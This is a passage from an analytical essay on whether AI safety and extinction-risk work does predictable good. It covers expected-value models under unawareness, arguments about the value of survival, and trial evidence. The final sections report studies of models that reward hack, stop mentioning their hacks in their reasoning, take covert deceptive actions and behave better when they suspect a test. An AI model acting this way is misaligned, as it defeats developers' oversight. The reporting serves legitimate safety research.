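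With these ranges, and with Malevolent's probability held fixed, settling only one of the two tests would not tell us whether the total is positive or negative. If we learned that each future's value was exactly the midpoint of its range, doubt about how the research changes the probabilities would still leave a total between −0.0038 and +0.0075. If we instead learned that the changes in probability were exactly at their midpoints, doubt about the values would leave a total between −0.005 and about +0.0088.

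### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni calls the full set of such results the *unawareness-inclusive expected value*, or UEV. It extends ordinary expected value to people who can describe possible outcomes only roughly. The construction has four steps:

1. List the hypotheses about the future, making sure that they do not overlap, and add the catch-all.
2. For each hypothesis, imagine some more specific versions of it.
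3. Give each specific version a value, and take a set of probability distributions over all of these versions, given the action in question.
4. Compute the action's expected value under each distribution.

In symbols, if P is the set of distributions and w is a specific version of the future, the UEV of an action s is

UEV(s) = { Σ p(w | s) × v(w), for every p in P }.

This is why a future in the model has a range of values instead of a single one. Suppose that, of the two versions of an AI takeover mentioned earlier, the one with the paperclips is worth 0 and the other is worth 1. If one distribution gives the paperclip version a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, then Rogue is worth 0.2 under the first distribution and 0.8 under the second.

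Precise probabilities for the four futures would therefore not be enough to avoid the problem. DiGiovanni points out that the argument still holds if a person is sure how likely each broad hypothesis is but can't say how likely the specific versions within it are.

The maximality rule compares actions one distribution at a time, so comparing their overall ranges can mislead. Suppose Benevolent is always worth 0.2 more than Rogue because the same factors raise or lower both equally. Rogue might be worth anything from 0 to 1 and Benevolent anything from 0.2 to 1.2. These ranges overlap a great deal, but moving one percentage point from Rogue to Benevolent still gains 0.002 on every distribution.

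In the worked model, DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that the specific versions of each future are independent of those of the others. Some links between futures seem likely, though. For example, if conscious beings in space colonies tend to have good lives, this could raise the value of several futures at once. A model that included such links might have a narrower set of results. Whether that set would still include both positive and negative results depends on how strong the links are.

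The UEV also has to include what the research causes other people to do. Suppose a grant is worth +1 on each of two distributions, but it leads another researcher to abandon a project worth +3 on the first and −3 on the second. The grant's total is −2 on the first distribution and +4 on the second, so it is no longer better than doing nothing. DiGiovanni notes that this can happen even though the abandoned project was not itself better than doing nothing.

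### The objection that the numbers are invented

All the ranges are guesses, so a sceptic could say that the calculation proves nothing about AI safety research. DiGiovanni agrees that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" but replies that this is the point, because nobody has reason to pick narrower ranges. If even a rough range is arbitrary, DiGiovanni argues, a single number is more arbitrary still, so it makes little sense to use one instead.

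This is a good reply to someone who wants to replace the ranges with a single best guess. It is less effective against someone who thinks the ranges are too wide, for example because they believe that AI safety research has no realistic chance of making takeover more likely, or that no plausible benevolent future is worth as little as 0.2. The calculation cannot prove them wrong, because the ranges are its inputs.

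So it matters which distributions belong in the set. A participant in *AMA*, a 2026 online question session with DiGiovanni, suggested that the set might contain either every distribution that the evidence does not rule out or only those that some positive reason supports. DiGiovanni accepted neither standard exactly, and said that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, including people who use precise probabilities. DiGiovanni suggested trying to choose a single distribution in the usual way and, wherever the choice among many seems arbitrary, including them all.

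The participant tested this with a coin that has one black and one grey side, drawn from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey is matched by one equally biased towards black. The drawn coin could have almost any bias, but the chance of grey is still one half, and DiGiovanni agrees. Not knowing the coin's bias is therefore not enough to require a range of probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks the catch-all is different because there are general reasons to doubt that its contents are balanced, even if we can't name any of those contents.

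One such reason is that we do not know how our habits of thought affect what we discover. In an example with made-up numbers, a researcher thinks the undiscovered considerations about her project are equally likely to be balanced (half are bad news) or grim (nine tenths are bad news). She then discovers a piece of bad news. How much more likely should she now think it is that the rest are grim?

- If she comes across good and bad news equally easily, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 64 per cent.
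- If she comes across bad news nine times as easily, she would probably have found some in either case, and it rises only to 52 per cent.
- If she comes across good news nine times as easily, the discovery is more telling, and it rises to 83 per cent.

She would need to know her own bias to choose between these answers.

But the spread in this example is limited, because the answer stays between 52 and 83 per cent for any bias between the two extremes. The participant in *AMA* asked whether doubts about biased discovery widen the set by a limited amount or without limit. If the amount is limited, a strong enough case based on known considerations could still settle the sign.

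The edges of the set are also unclear. Jesse Clifton, a judge in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, called the boundaries of such sets "hopelessly fuzzy" (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary draws the line where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The midpoint calculation above crosses that line because moving one endpoint by half a percentage point reverses its sign, but a calculation with a much larger margin might not.

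DiGiovanni's summary uses the worked model to illustrate the premise that our understanding is too coarse, and gives separate arguments for that premise. This seems the right way to read the model. The six results show that if a person can't exclude any of these combinations of guesses, the maximality rule gives them no reason to prefer the research to doing nothing, or the reverse. They don't show that the research is harmful, or that harm is as likely as benefit.

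To avoid this result, a donor would have to rule out every combination with a negative total, not only the three in the table. To rule out the case with a total of −0.0122, the donor needs an argument that human control is worth much more than AI control, or that less of the probability would go to Other. For −0.0045, evidence that the research does not make takeover more likely would be enough. For −0.0003, the donor has to show that preventing a takeover mostly does not lead to some other disaster.

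## Arguments about whether the intended outcome is good

Nobody can observe whether human control of the future would be worth much more than AI control, so people can only settle the question by argument. Evaluators can compare how many children die with and without bednets, but the effects of preventing human extinction would unfold over millions of years, and there is no second Earth for comparison.

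Forecasting doesn't resolve uncertainty about whether the long-term future will be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, collects evidence on how long forecasts stay reliable. Philip Tetlock studied experts' political and economic predictions for 20 years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. Some demographers think that nobody should forecast population more than about 30 years ahead. Yet published estimates of the value of human survival assume that people's lives will be good on average over the next 100 million to 10 billion years.

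Some facts about the far future are still predictable. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, rely on *persistent states*, conditions the world is likely to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is one, since humans are very unlikely to evolve twice. If there were no humans in the year 3000, we could predict that there would be none a million years later, without forecasting anything in between. But the persistence of extinction doesn't help us predict whether people would be happy if humanity survived.

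### The case that survival is good

Greaves and MacAskill assume that people will, on average, have lives of significantly positive welfare. They combine this with total utilitarianism, which values a world by adding up the welfare of everyone in it. On their most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point then saves, in expectation,

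10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives.

On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ people, the same cut in risk saves 10¹⁶ lives. These figures are large because of the population estimate, and they count as benefits because Greaves and MacAskill assume that the average life is good. If the average life were equally bad, the same cut would do just as much harm.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) begin their case by extrapolating from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, many wild animals may too, and people who settle other planets might take animals with them.

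Their model of such a future gives a positive total if it weights each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, and a negative total if it uses the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human under the first weighting and a hundredth under the second, where the suffering of wild animals outweighs human happiness. Two people could therefore agree on every physical fact about this future and still disagree about whether it was good.

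Brauner and Grosse-Holz also have a more general argument, about what future agents will want:

1. These agents will have much more powerful tools than we do, so their preferences will largely determine what the future contains.
2. If they reflect on their values, they will do so with more knowledge and more time than we have. Their conclusions should overlap with those we would reach on reflection.
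3. If their values drift instead, they will probably end up wanting things that we are indifferent to. The range of possible values is vast, and very few are the exact opposite of ours.

On this view, future agents will spend more on things we would value than on things we would hate. For example, some might create huge numbers of minds designed for bliss, while few would want to create minds designed for agony.

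The argument is about what agents aim at, but much of the worst harm today is unintended. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects like this could outweigh the intended benefits. They think it plausible that minds designed for happiness would matter more, because they would produce more welfare per unit of resources. Such minds could offset the harm only if somebody created them on a large scale. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on a majority of welfare-focused moral views, but not an overwhelming one.

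The expected value of humanity's survival could be negative even if good futures are much more likely than bad ones. Suppose that, if humanity survives, it has a 60 per cent chance of a future worth +1, a 35 per cent chance of one worth nothing and a 5 per cent chance of a terrible one. Survival then has negative expected value if the terrible future is worse than −12. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that an effort to secure a long, happy future also raises the chance of a long, miserable one. In this example, each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of a good future and 0.05 to the chance of a terrible one.

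The philosopher Derek Parfit also leaned towards optimism, but he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that this is a much weaker claim than saying they will.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz base part of their case on benefits other than survival. Efforts to prevent extinction by pandemics or nuclear war also prevent smaller catastrophes, which could leave the survivors with worse values or riskier technology. They estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction does. They also expect the same efforts to promote peace and cooperation. These off-target effects support implementation robustness, but they don't show that survival itself is good.

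### The case for doubt

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, thinks that optimists have looked at too few of the relevant arguments. He lists six kinds of argument for a good future, six for a bad one and eleven that could go either way. Many of them pull against each other:

- Over the centuries, people have reduced violence, disease and poverty. They have also built factory farms.
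- Beings that can suffer might usually be able to protect their own interests. But most minds in the far future might be small digital ones with no political power.
- Powerful agents gain from cooperating with each other. They can also gain from threats, such as threatening to torture simulated copies of a rival.

Anthis gave each argument a weight and tried several ways of adding up his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive.

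These percentages describe the results of his different methods, not the probabilities that the future will be good or bad. The weights are subjective, and he warns that the arguments overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence twice. He recommends taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". The exercise is still a useful check on the optimists because it shows that someone can go through the arguments systematically and not find that survival is clearly good.

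Anthis thinks preventing extinction should be a priority only if survival is highly valuable, because the same money could be spent on improving the quality of future lives. He does not conclude that extinction would be welcome.

### How much doubt the case can bear

*Axiological Cluelessness* distinguishes a strong and a weak form of doubt. In the strong form, we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad thousands of years from now. For every possible utopia there is an equally likely dystopia, so the far future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction is still good, but only for the people alive today. In the weak form, we know a little, but our ignorance still affects what we should do.

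The preprint tests both forms on an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie from 2017. They considered spending $250 billion on health systems around the world, which they expected to cut the risk of extinction from a pandemic this century by one per cent of its current level. The cost of saving one year of life is

C / (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N is the risk without the spending, L is the number of life-years that extinction would cost, and R is 0.01. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10¹⁶. Estimates of N run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. With the highest of these, a year of life costs 12.5 cents, while GiveWell's top charities save one for about $100.

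Under the strong form of doubt, only the eight billion people alive today count. At 50 years each, L falls to 4 × 10¹¹, and the cost rises from 12.5 cents to $3,125. According to the preprint, the spending then fails to match GiveWell's charities on five of the six estimates of N. But it should fail on all six, because even the highest estimate of N gives a cost of $3,125.

For the weak form, the preprint uses a range of possible futures, from one in which all life-years are good to one in which all are bad. It starts by treating them as equally likely, then shifts probability towards the better half. It reports that a 50.1 per cent chance of a good future is enough for the spending to beat GiveWell's charities on four of the six estimates.

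The formula doesn't support this result. The average future in the better half of the row is half as good as the best one, so a 50.1 per cent chance is worth

(0.501 − 0.499) × ½ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹³ life-years.

If the risk is 1 in 50, a life-year then costs $125, which is close to GiveWell's figure. But Greaves and MacAskill combine the two methods that give lower estimates and arrive at a risk of about 1 in 22,000. At that risk, a life-year costs $55,000, and it would still cost $110 even if the donor were certain that the future will be good. So the confidence a donor needs depends on the risk of extinction and, as a separate calculation in the preprint shows, on how many people will live in the future.

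The strong form uses the principle of indifference to reach an estimate of exactly zero, which is as precise as any other point estimate. But the arguments for a good future and for a bad one are not symmetrical, so someone might say only that the chance of a good future is between 45 and 55 per cent. On the same model, survival is then worth between −5 × 10¹⁴ and +5 × 10¹⁴ life-years. The 4 × 10¹¹ life-years of people alive today are more than a thousand times smaller than either bound, so including them doesn't settle whether the total is positive or negative. Under the maximality rule, a person who counted only total consequences would have no reason to prefer preventing extinction to allowing it.

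### Human-led and AI-led futures

MacAskill distinguished two meanings of "extinction" during Existential Choices Debate Week, an online event on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. *Human extinction* means that no humans or descendants of humans remain, including digital copies of people. *Total extinction* means that no intelligent life from Earth remains. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would cause human extinction but not total extinction.

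Preventing rule by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, is a choice between two long-lasting civilisations rather than between survival and extinction. Greaves and MacAskill argue that an AI-led future could have as many inhabitants as a human-led one. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so the AI would have reason to settle other stars. It might need a huge workforce, whose members might be conscious. A donor can therefore favour human rule without first showing that survival is better than extinction.

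Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, according to nearly all moral views, a future shaped by human values would be better than one shaped by an AI with arbitrary goals. Such an AI would have no reason to create happy minds and would probably not care about the welfare of the digital minds that work for it. Humans have at least some concern for others, and even a little concern might do a lot of good if they could design minds that enjoyed their lives.

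Human-controlled and AI-led futures are both very broad categories, which makes them hard to compare. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who is the first to develop superhuman AI, uses an AI army and police force to end all opposition, and then hands power to an AI that shares his goals. This might count as human control, at least at first. An AI that seized power could share much of human morality, or it could fill space with suffering workers.

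The other difficulty is that humans care about others' feelings but sometimes want to hurt them. Anthis lists several reasons why people with advanced technology might cause great suffering, including entertainment, scientific experiments, revenge and sadism. An AI indifferent to feelings would lack some of these motives. He also points out that an AI faithful to human values might care about animals and digital minds only as much as humans do, which may not be enough.

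An example with invented numbers shows how these points interact. Suppose that an AI-led future is worth zero, and that people in a human-led future spend nine tenths of their resources creating happiness and a tenth on cruelty. If a unit of cruelty is as bad as a unit of happiness is good, the human-led future is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. If cruelty is ten times as bad, it is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, and AI rule would be better. But if the AI's workers suffer enough to make its future worth −0.2, human rule is better again. A donor therefore needs a view on how to weigh suffering against happiness and some idea of how an indifferent AI would treat its workers.

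The writers disagree about how clear the comparison is. Anthis calls it "extremely unclear", citing earlier work that looked only at the total amount of suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are confident about it but give only a short argument. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) announced a March debate on the Forum about part of this question, namely whether a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, go well for other sentient beings too.

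### Aliens and cooperation without contact

If humanity disappears, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or an alien civilisation might spread into this part of the universe, and use the same stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that the values of such beings would overlap less with ours than those of future humans. They conclude that anyone pessimistic about human space settlement should become less opposed to human survival, because the alternative might be worse.

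How much this matters depends on guesses about how likely others are to settle the same region if humans die out, and how bad that would be compared with human settlement. Suppose a pessimist values human settlement at −1, and settlement by others has probability p and would be x times as bad. Extinction is then worth −px, so the pessimist should prefer survival only if px is greater than 1. If p is one half, settlement by others must be more than twice as bad as human settlement for the pessimist to prefer survival.

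It isn't obvious that aliens who settled space in our place would make the outcome worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves argue that unfamiliar agents are more likely to be indifferent to what we value than opposed to it. Indifferent aliens would create less of what we value, but perhaps also less of what we hate. They might also arrive much later and reach fewer stars than humans could have.

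Aliens make less difference to the choice between human and AI rule. If humans and AIs would spread equally far, they would leave aliens the same amount of space. Aliens become important if preventing an AI takeover leads to some other disaster, such as a war, after which nobody from Earth settles space. In DiGiovanni's worked model, such cases fall under "Other".

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who can't affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it expects the other to reason in the same way. For example, a civilisation might spend some of its resources on what distant civilisations value, expecting that similar civilisations elsewhere are doing the same for it.

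Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention acausal trade as one speculative way surviving humans might improve the rest of the universe. But a misaligned AI might make such trades too. We have no evidence about whether humans or AIs would do more good through them, so acausal trade widens the range of possible values for both futures without favouring either.

### Replies to the doubts

A donor could argue that failing to find a plausible way an outcome could be harmful is evidence that it is not. But people have already found plausible harms from survival, such as the spread of animal suffering to other planets. The argument is more relevant to harms that nobody has thought of, where its strength depends on how good the search was.

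Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some hidden consideration makes the outcome bad, then searches for one and finds nothing. If the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding such a consideration if it existed, the probability that one exists falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17 per cent. If the search had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability falls to 0.45/0.95, or about 47 per cent. GiveWell's search for harms from bednets could draw on a track record, so it is probably closer to the first case than any search for effects over the next billion years could be.

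Another reply is that reducing the risk of extinction is a narrow, measurable aim, so nobody needs to estimate the total value of the future. Asteroids are the best example. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and tracked over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Even for asteroids, Greaves and MacAskill have to assume that one ten kilometres wide would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone if it hit, and that preparation would reduce that chance by a twentieth.

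All these figures are evidence about whether the survey reduces extinction risk, which is condition (i) of implementation robustness, but not about whether survival is good. A person who wants humanity to survive for its own sake, or for the sake of people alive today, can accept this limit, but an impartial altruist who wants the best total outcome still has to determine whether survival is good.

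Some people answer doubts about whether humanity's survival would be good by appealing to *option value*, the benefit of being able to decide later. If humanity survives, later generations can learn more and change course, while extinction is final. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this benefit is real but modest. They modelled a case in which the value of the future had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and +0.9, and the option not to settle space added 0.07. The benefit is small because the futures that most need a change of course are run by cruel or indifferent agents, who wouldn't change it.

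Anthis argues that the appeal to option value is circular because it assumes that people will use their options well, which is what the pessimist doubts. He also thinks that the option may not last, since a civilisation that has sent self-copying probes to other stars has no easy way to stop. Option value could decide the question if the arguments for and against survival were almost exactly equal, but it is too small to do so when the plausible values of survival are spread widely on both sides of zero.

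### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

A donor who can't tell whether survival is good could choose a different target and try to make the future better if humanity does survive. MacAskill defends this priority in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. He splits the value of the future into two factors, the chance of surviving and how well things go if we do. In symbols,

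V = S × Q,

where S is the probability of survival and Q is the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, with extinction counting as zero.

Suppose that the probability of survival, S, is 0.9 and the quality of the future if we survive, Q, is 0.2, on a scale where the best achievable future is worth 1. Raising S by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the expected value of the future. Raising Q by 0.01 adds 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, more than four times as much. The lower Q is, the more room there is to improve it. One contributor to the Forum's debate week suggested that humanity could avoid extinction and still miss more than 99 per cent of its potential.

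This doesn't show that spending money on quality does more good, because the two improvements may not cost the same. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it is easier to prevent a particular disaster this century than to influence the distant future in other ways. Greaves and MacAskill offer AI as a possible exception, since an AI that gained control of civilisation could keep the same goals for as long as civilisation lasted.

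Targeting quality has a clear advantage for outcome robustness, because raising Q is good whether Q is positive or negative. The donor doesn't need to know whether survival is better than extinction. But this is partly true by definition, as it was when the father made total value his target, and the donor still has to find a project that raises Q. A concrete target, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, is easier to pursue, but the donor has to show that preventing it would make the future better on average.

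Projects that improve the future may also change the chance of having one. For small changes,

ΔV = S × ΔQ + Q × ΔS,

so doubt about the value of survival returns in the last term. Suppose that S is 0.9, that Q could be anything from −0.5 to +0.5, and that a project raises Q by 0.01 wherever it lies in that range. The improvement in quality is worth 0.009. If the project changes the probability of survival by 0.1 percentage points in either direction, this adds or subtracts at most 0.0005, and the total stays positive. If it changes the probability by two percentage points, the side effect could be as bad as −0.01 and the total could be negative. The donor can therefore leave the value of survival unsettled only if the project affects quality much more than it affects survival.

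In March 2025, the Forum debated this choice of target. Users voted on whether it is better for additional work to reduce the chance of "our extinction" or to increase the value of futures where "we survive". They could place their avatar on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and attach a comment (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). The organisers published the final vote as an image in a round-up, *Best of*, without percentages in the text.

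The vote is weak evidence even about what people interested in effective altruism believe. The voters were Forum users who chose to take part, not a random sample, and the wording made their votes hard to interpret. MacAskill read the statement as referring to total extinction, so on his reading someone whose top priority was to stop AI from killing everyone should have voted against reducing "extinction". A vote against could therefore come from someone who wanted to save humanity from AI or from someone who doubted that saving humanity was good. MacAskill expected few people who understood the statement properly to agree with it.

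Some participants rejected the choice between improving the chance of survival and improving the value of the future. In the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, one voter remarked that much of the work people do affects both. Another participant in the debate week objected that few interventions predictably affect one and not the other. If so, a donor who has decided which one to target still needs evidence about what a particular project will affect.

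## Experiments on whether interventions move their target as intended

A controlled experiment gives the most direct evidence of what an intervention affects. Researchers apply the intervention to one group of people, schools or copies of an AI system, but not to a control group. If they assign the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference between them probably comes from the intervention.

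The father could run such an experiment on piano practice. He tosses a coin every morning, reminds his daughter only if it lands heads, and writes down how long she plays. If she averages 25 minutes on heads days and 20 on tails days, he estimates that a reminder adds five minutes. This is evidence for condition (i) of implementation robustness, that the intervention moves the target in the intended direction. The evidence covers only the weeks of the experiment and only the time she spent playing, since he didn't record whether she was paying attention.

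### Prison visits for young offenders

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in New Jersey began telling visiting teenagers frightening things about prison, hoping to deter them from crime. "Scared Straight", a 1979 television documentary about the programme, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed law-abiding for three months afterwards. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme, which cost less than a dollar per participant in Maryland.

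The documentary had no control group. In a later trial of the New Jersey programme, 41 per cent of the young people who visited the prison committed new offences within six months, compared with 11 per cent of those who did not visit. So 89 per cent of the control group stayed out of trouble without any programme, which makes the documentary's 94 per cent much less impressive. (The groups are not strictly comparable, since some of the young people in the trial had no record of delinquency.)

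Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed nine trials of prison visits involving 946 young people in eight US states between 1967 and 1992. The reviewers could combine reoffending figures from seven of the trials. An odds ratio above 1 means more offending among those who visited.

| Programme | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
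|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 5.45 | 1.65 to 18.02 |
| Michigan, 1967 | 3.75 | 1.11 to 12.67 |
| California | 2.09 | 0.86 to 5.09 |
| Illinois | 1.51 | 0.61 to 3.77 |
| Texas | 1.48 | 0.57 to 3.83 |
| Virginia | 1.09 | 0.44 to 2.66 |
| Michigan, 1979 | 1.05 | 0.54 to 2.07 |

Five of the seven intervals include 1, so those trials could not rule out that the visits had no effect. But all seven estimates point towards harm. If the visits had no effect and each trial were equally likely to err in either direction, all seven would point towards harm one time in 128.

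The reviewers' Cochrane version, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2022), gives a combined odds ratio of 1.68, with an interval from 1.20 to 2.36. If 30 per cent of a group would offend without a visit, their odds of offending are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 0.72, so about 42 per cent would offend after a visit. The interval corresponds to a range of 34 to 50 per cent.

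The New Jersey trial has the most dramatic result, but it is seriously flawed because only eight of the eleven agencies referring young people followed the random assignment. Excluding the trial lowers the combined odds ratio to 1.47 (interval 1.03 to 2.11). That is weaker evidence of harm, but still far from the benefit the programme's supporters expected.

Poor delivery doesn't explain the failure either. None of the evaluators reported problems in carrying out the visits, so the young people got the programme as its designers intended. The programme failed because the designers were wrong about how a visit affects behaviour.

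Someone who measured a different variable could easily have missed this. In California, 81 per cent of the participants were arrested within a year, against 67 per cent of the control group. Yet the participants scored better on all eight measures of attitude, and those who were rearrested went longer before it happened, 4.1 months on average instead of 3.3. In Texas, young people who went through the programme reported less delinquency than the control group, while court records showed more, though neither difference was statistically significant. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys unanimously supported the visits.

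Trials do not usually find harm of this kind. *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* (Liebman, 2024) cites an earlier review of ten randomised trials of large US federal programmes, nine of which found weak or no positive effects. A result near zero is hard to interpret because the programme may not work, the control group may have got similar help elsewhere, the trial may have been too small to detect an effect, or the benefits may have been in outcomes nobody measured.

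### Two versions of a literacy programme

Even a well-run trial with a clear result may be weak evidence of how the next project of the same kind will turn out. In *Making the Grade*, Kerwin and Thornton (2021) tested two versions of a programme that taught Ugandan children to read and write in their mother tongue first. In the full version, teachers received residential training, monthly classroom visits from programme staff, scripted lessons, books, writing slates and clocks.

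The local government could not afford to offer the programme everywhere, so the researchers designed a cheaper version, similar to what the government might adopt. This version left out the slates and clocks, cut the number of support visits, and used a "cascade", in which staff train some people who then train others. These changes were relatively small by a standard set of indicators for comparing such programmes.

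Kaffenberger's *Considering Construct Validity* compares the full and cheaper versions of the programme with 50 education programmes from an earlier review. The full version ranks first and the cheaper one second to last. The full version raised reading scores by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain lifts an average pupil above about 74 per cent of the control group. The cheaper version produced a reading gain small enough to be due to chance and lowered advanced writing scores by 0.33 standard deviations. On the same assumption, that drop would put an average pupil ahead of only 37 per cent of the control group.

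The cheaper version looks successful on other measures. It improved children's ability to write their first name by 0.45 standard deviations. In their first account of the trial, Thornton and Kerwin (2015) reported that it raised knowledge of letter names by 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the full version, and was slightly more cost-effective by this measure. It must therefore have cost less than about 40 per cent as much as the full version. Choosing by letter names learned per dollar would have favoured the cheaper version, even though it made children worse at writing sentences.

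The cheaper version changed three things at once, so we can't tell from the comparison alone which change made the results worse. Testing every combination isn't practical, since Kaffenberger estimates there are thousands of possible designs. She distinguishes the familiar question of whether a programme that worked in one place will work in another from the question of what counts as the same programme. "AI safety research" is a much looser label than "teacher training", so a donor should be careful about treating a successful trial of one safety technique as evidence for the whole field.

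Who runs a programme can matter as much as its design. Kaffenberger describes a scheme in Kenya that hired teachers on short contracts. The scheme improved learning when a charity ran it but had no significant effect when the government did.

A programme can also raise the average while harming some participants. Buhl-Wiggers, Kerwin and colleagues (2021), in *Some Children Left Behind*, found that the Ugandan programme raised test scores by 1.40 standard deviations on average, but that the standard deviation of its effect across pupils was more than 1.0. If the effects followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of exactly 1.0, about 8 per cent of pupils would have learned less because of the programme.

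### A penalty on written reasoning

AI researchers can make cleaner comparisons than researchers who study teenagers or schools, because they can train two copies of the same model differently and give them identical tasks. But measuring the right variable is no easier for them.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model.

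Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Hacking seems to have become more common (second row), and the reasoning became a worse guide to what the model was doing (third row). A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that the penalty had worked very well.

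The rows fit together if we treat the number of hacks a reader can see as a product:

visible hacks = all hacks × share that the model mentions.

The share of hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 89 of them mentioned, there were 126 at the end, 80 of them mentioned. Someone who counted hacks by reading the reasoning would report a fall of about 10 per cent, although unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. These figures are approximate because the 26 per cent refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases.

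Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty could not affect the model's reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The 26 per cent rise is weaker evidence against the penalty because it compares the start and end of a single run, and a model might learn more shortcuts during training even without the penalty.

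If the target is honest reasoning, the penalty clearly backfired and so failed condition (i). If the target is how often the model hacks, we don't know that the penalty moved it the wrong way. The loss of readable reasoning is then an off-target effect, but it could be more serious than any effect on hacking, because developers rely on that reasoning to find other kinds of misbehaviour.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a report is good news to the extent that the testers could detect cheating the models did not mention.

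### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train models out of *scheming*, which means pretending to share the developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Because nobody can observe scheming directly, the researchers counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

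Researchers gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. One principle forbids covert actions, and another requires the model to refuse a task and tell someone if it can't comply with the principles. The researchers hoped that a model that reasons from principles would behave well in situations not seen in training. A model that had only learned which actions are punished might just become more careful not to get caught.

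OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold after training, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. Other researchers independently built the more than 180 test environments, in 26 groups, and made them different from those used in training.

The training reduced deception less on a second measure. OpenAI has a set of conversations that resemble real use, some of which might lead a model to deceive, for example by saying that it has fixed a user's code when it hasn't. In these conversations, the rate of deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the two results directly. It does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

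Part of the measured fall in covert actions may come from models recognising tests instead of from greater honesty. The trained models recognised tests more often than before training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning in which a model considered whether it was being tested, and rarer when they added such reasoning.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 2 per cent when it does. Before training it suspects a test 40 per cent of the time, and afterwards 90 per cent of the time:

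- before: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 per cent;
- after: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 per cent.

The measured rate falls by 70 per cent, although the model is as deceptive as before in each situation. In this example, recognition alone could not push the rate below 2 per cent, so a fall to 0.4 per cent would have to include some real improvement. With different starting rates, recognition could explain more or less of the fall.

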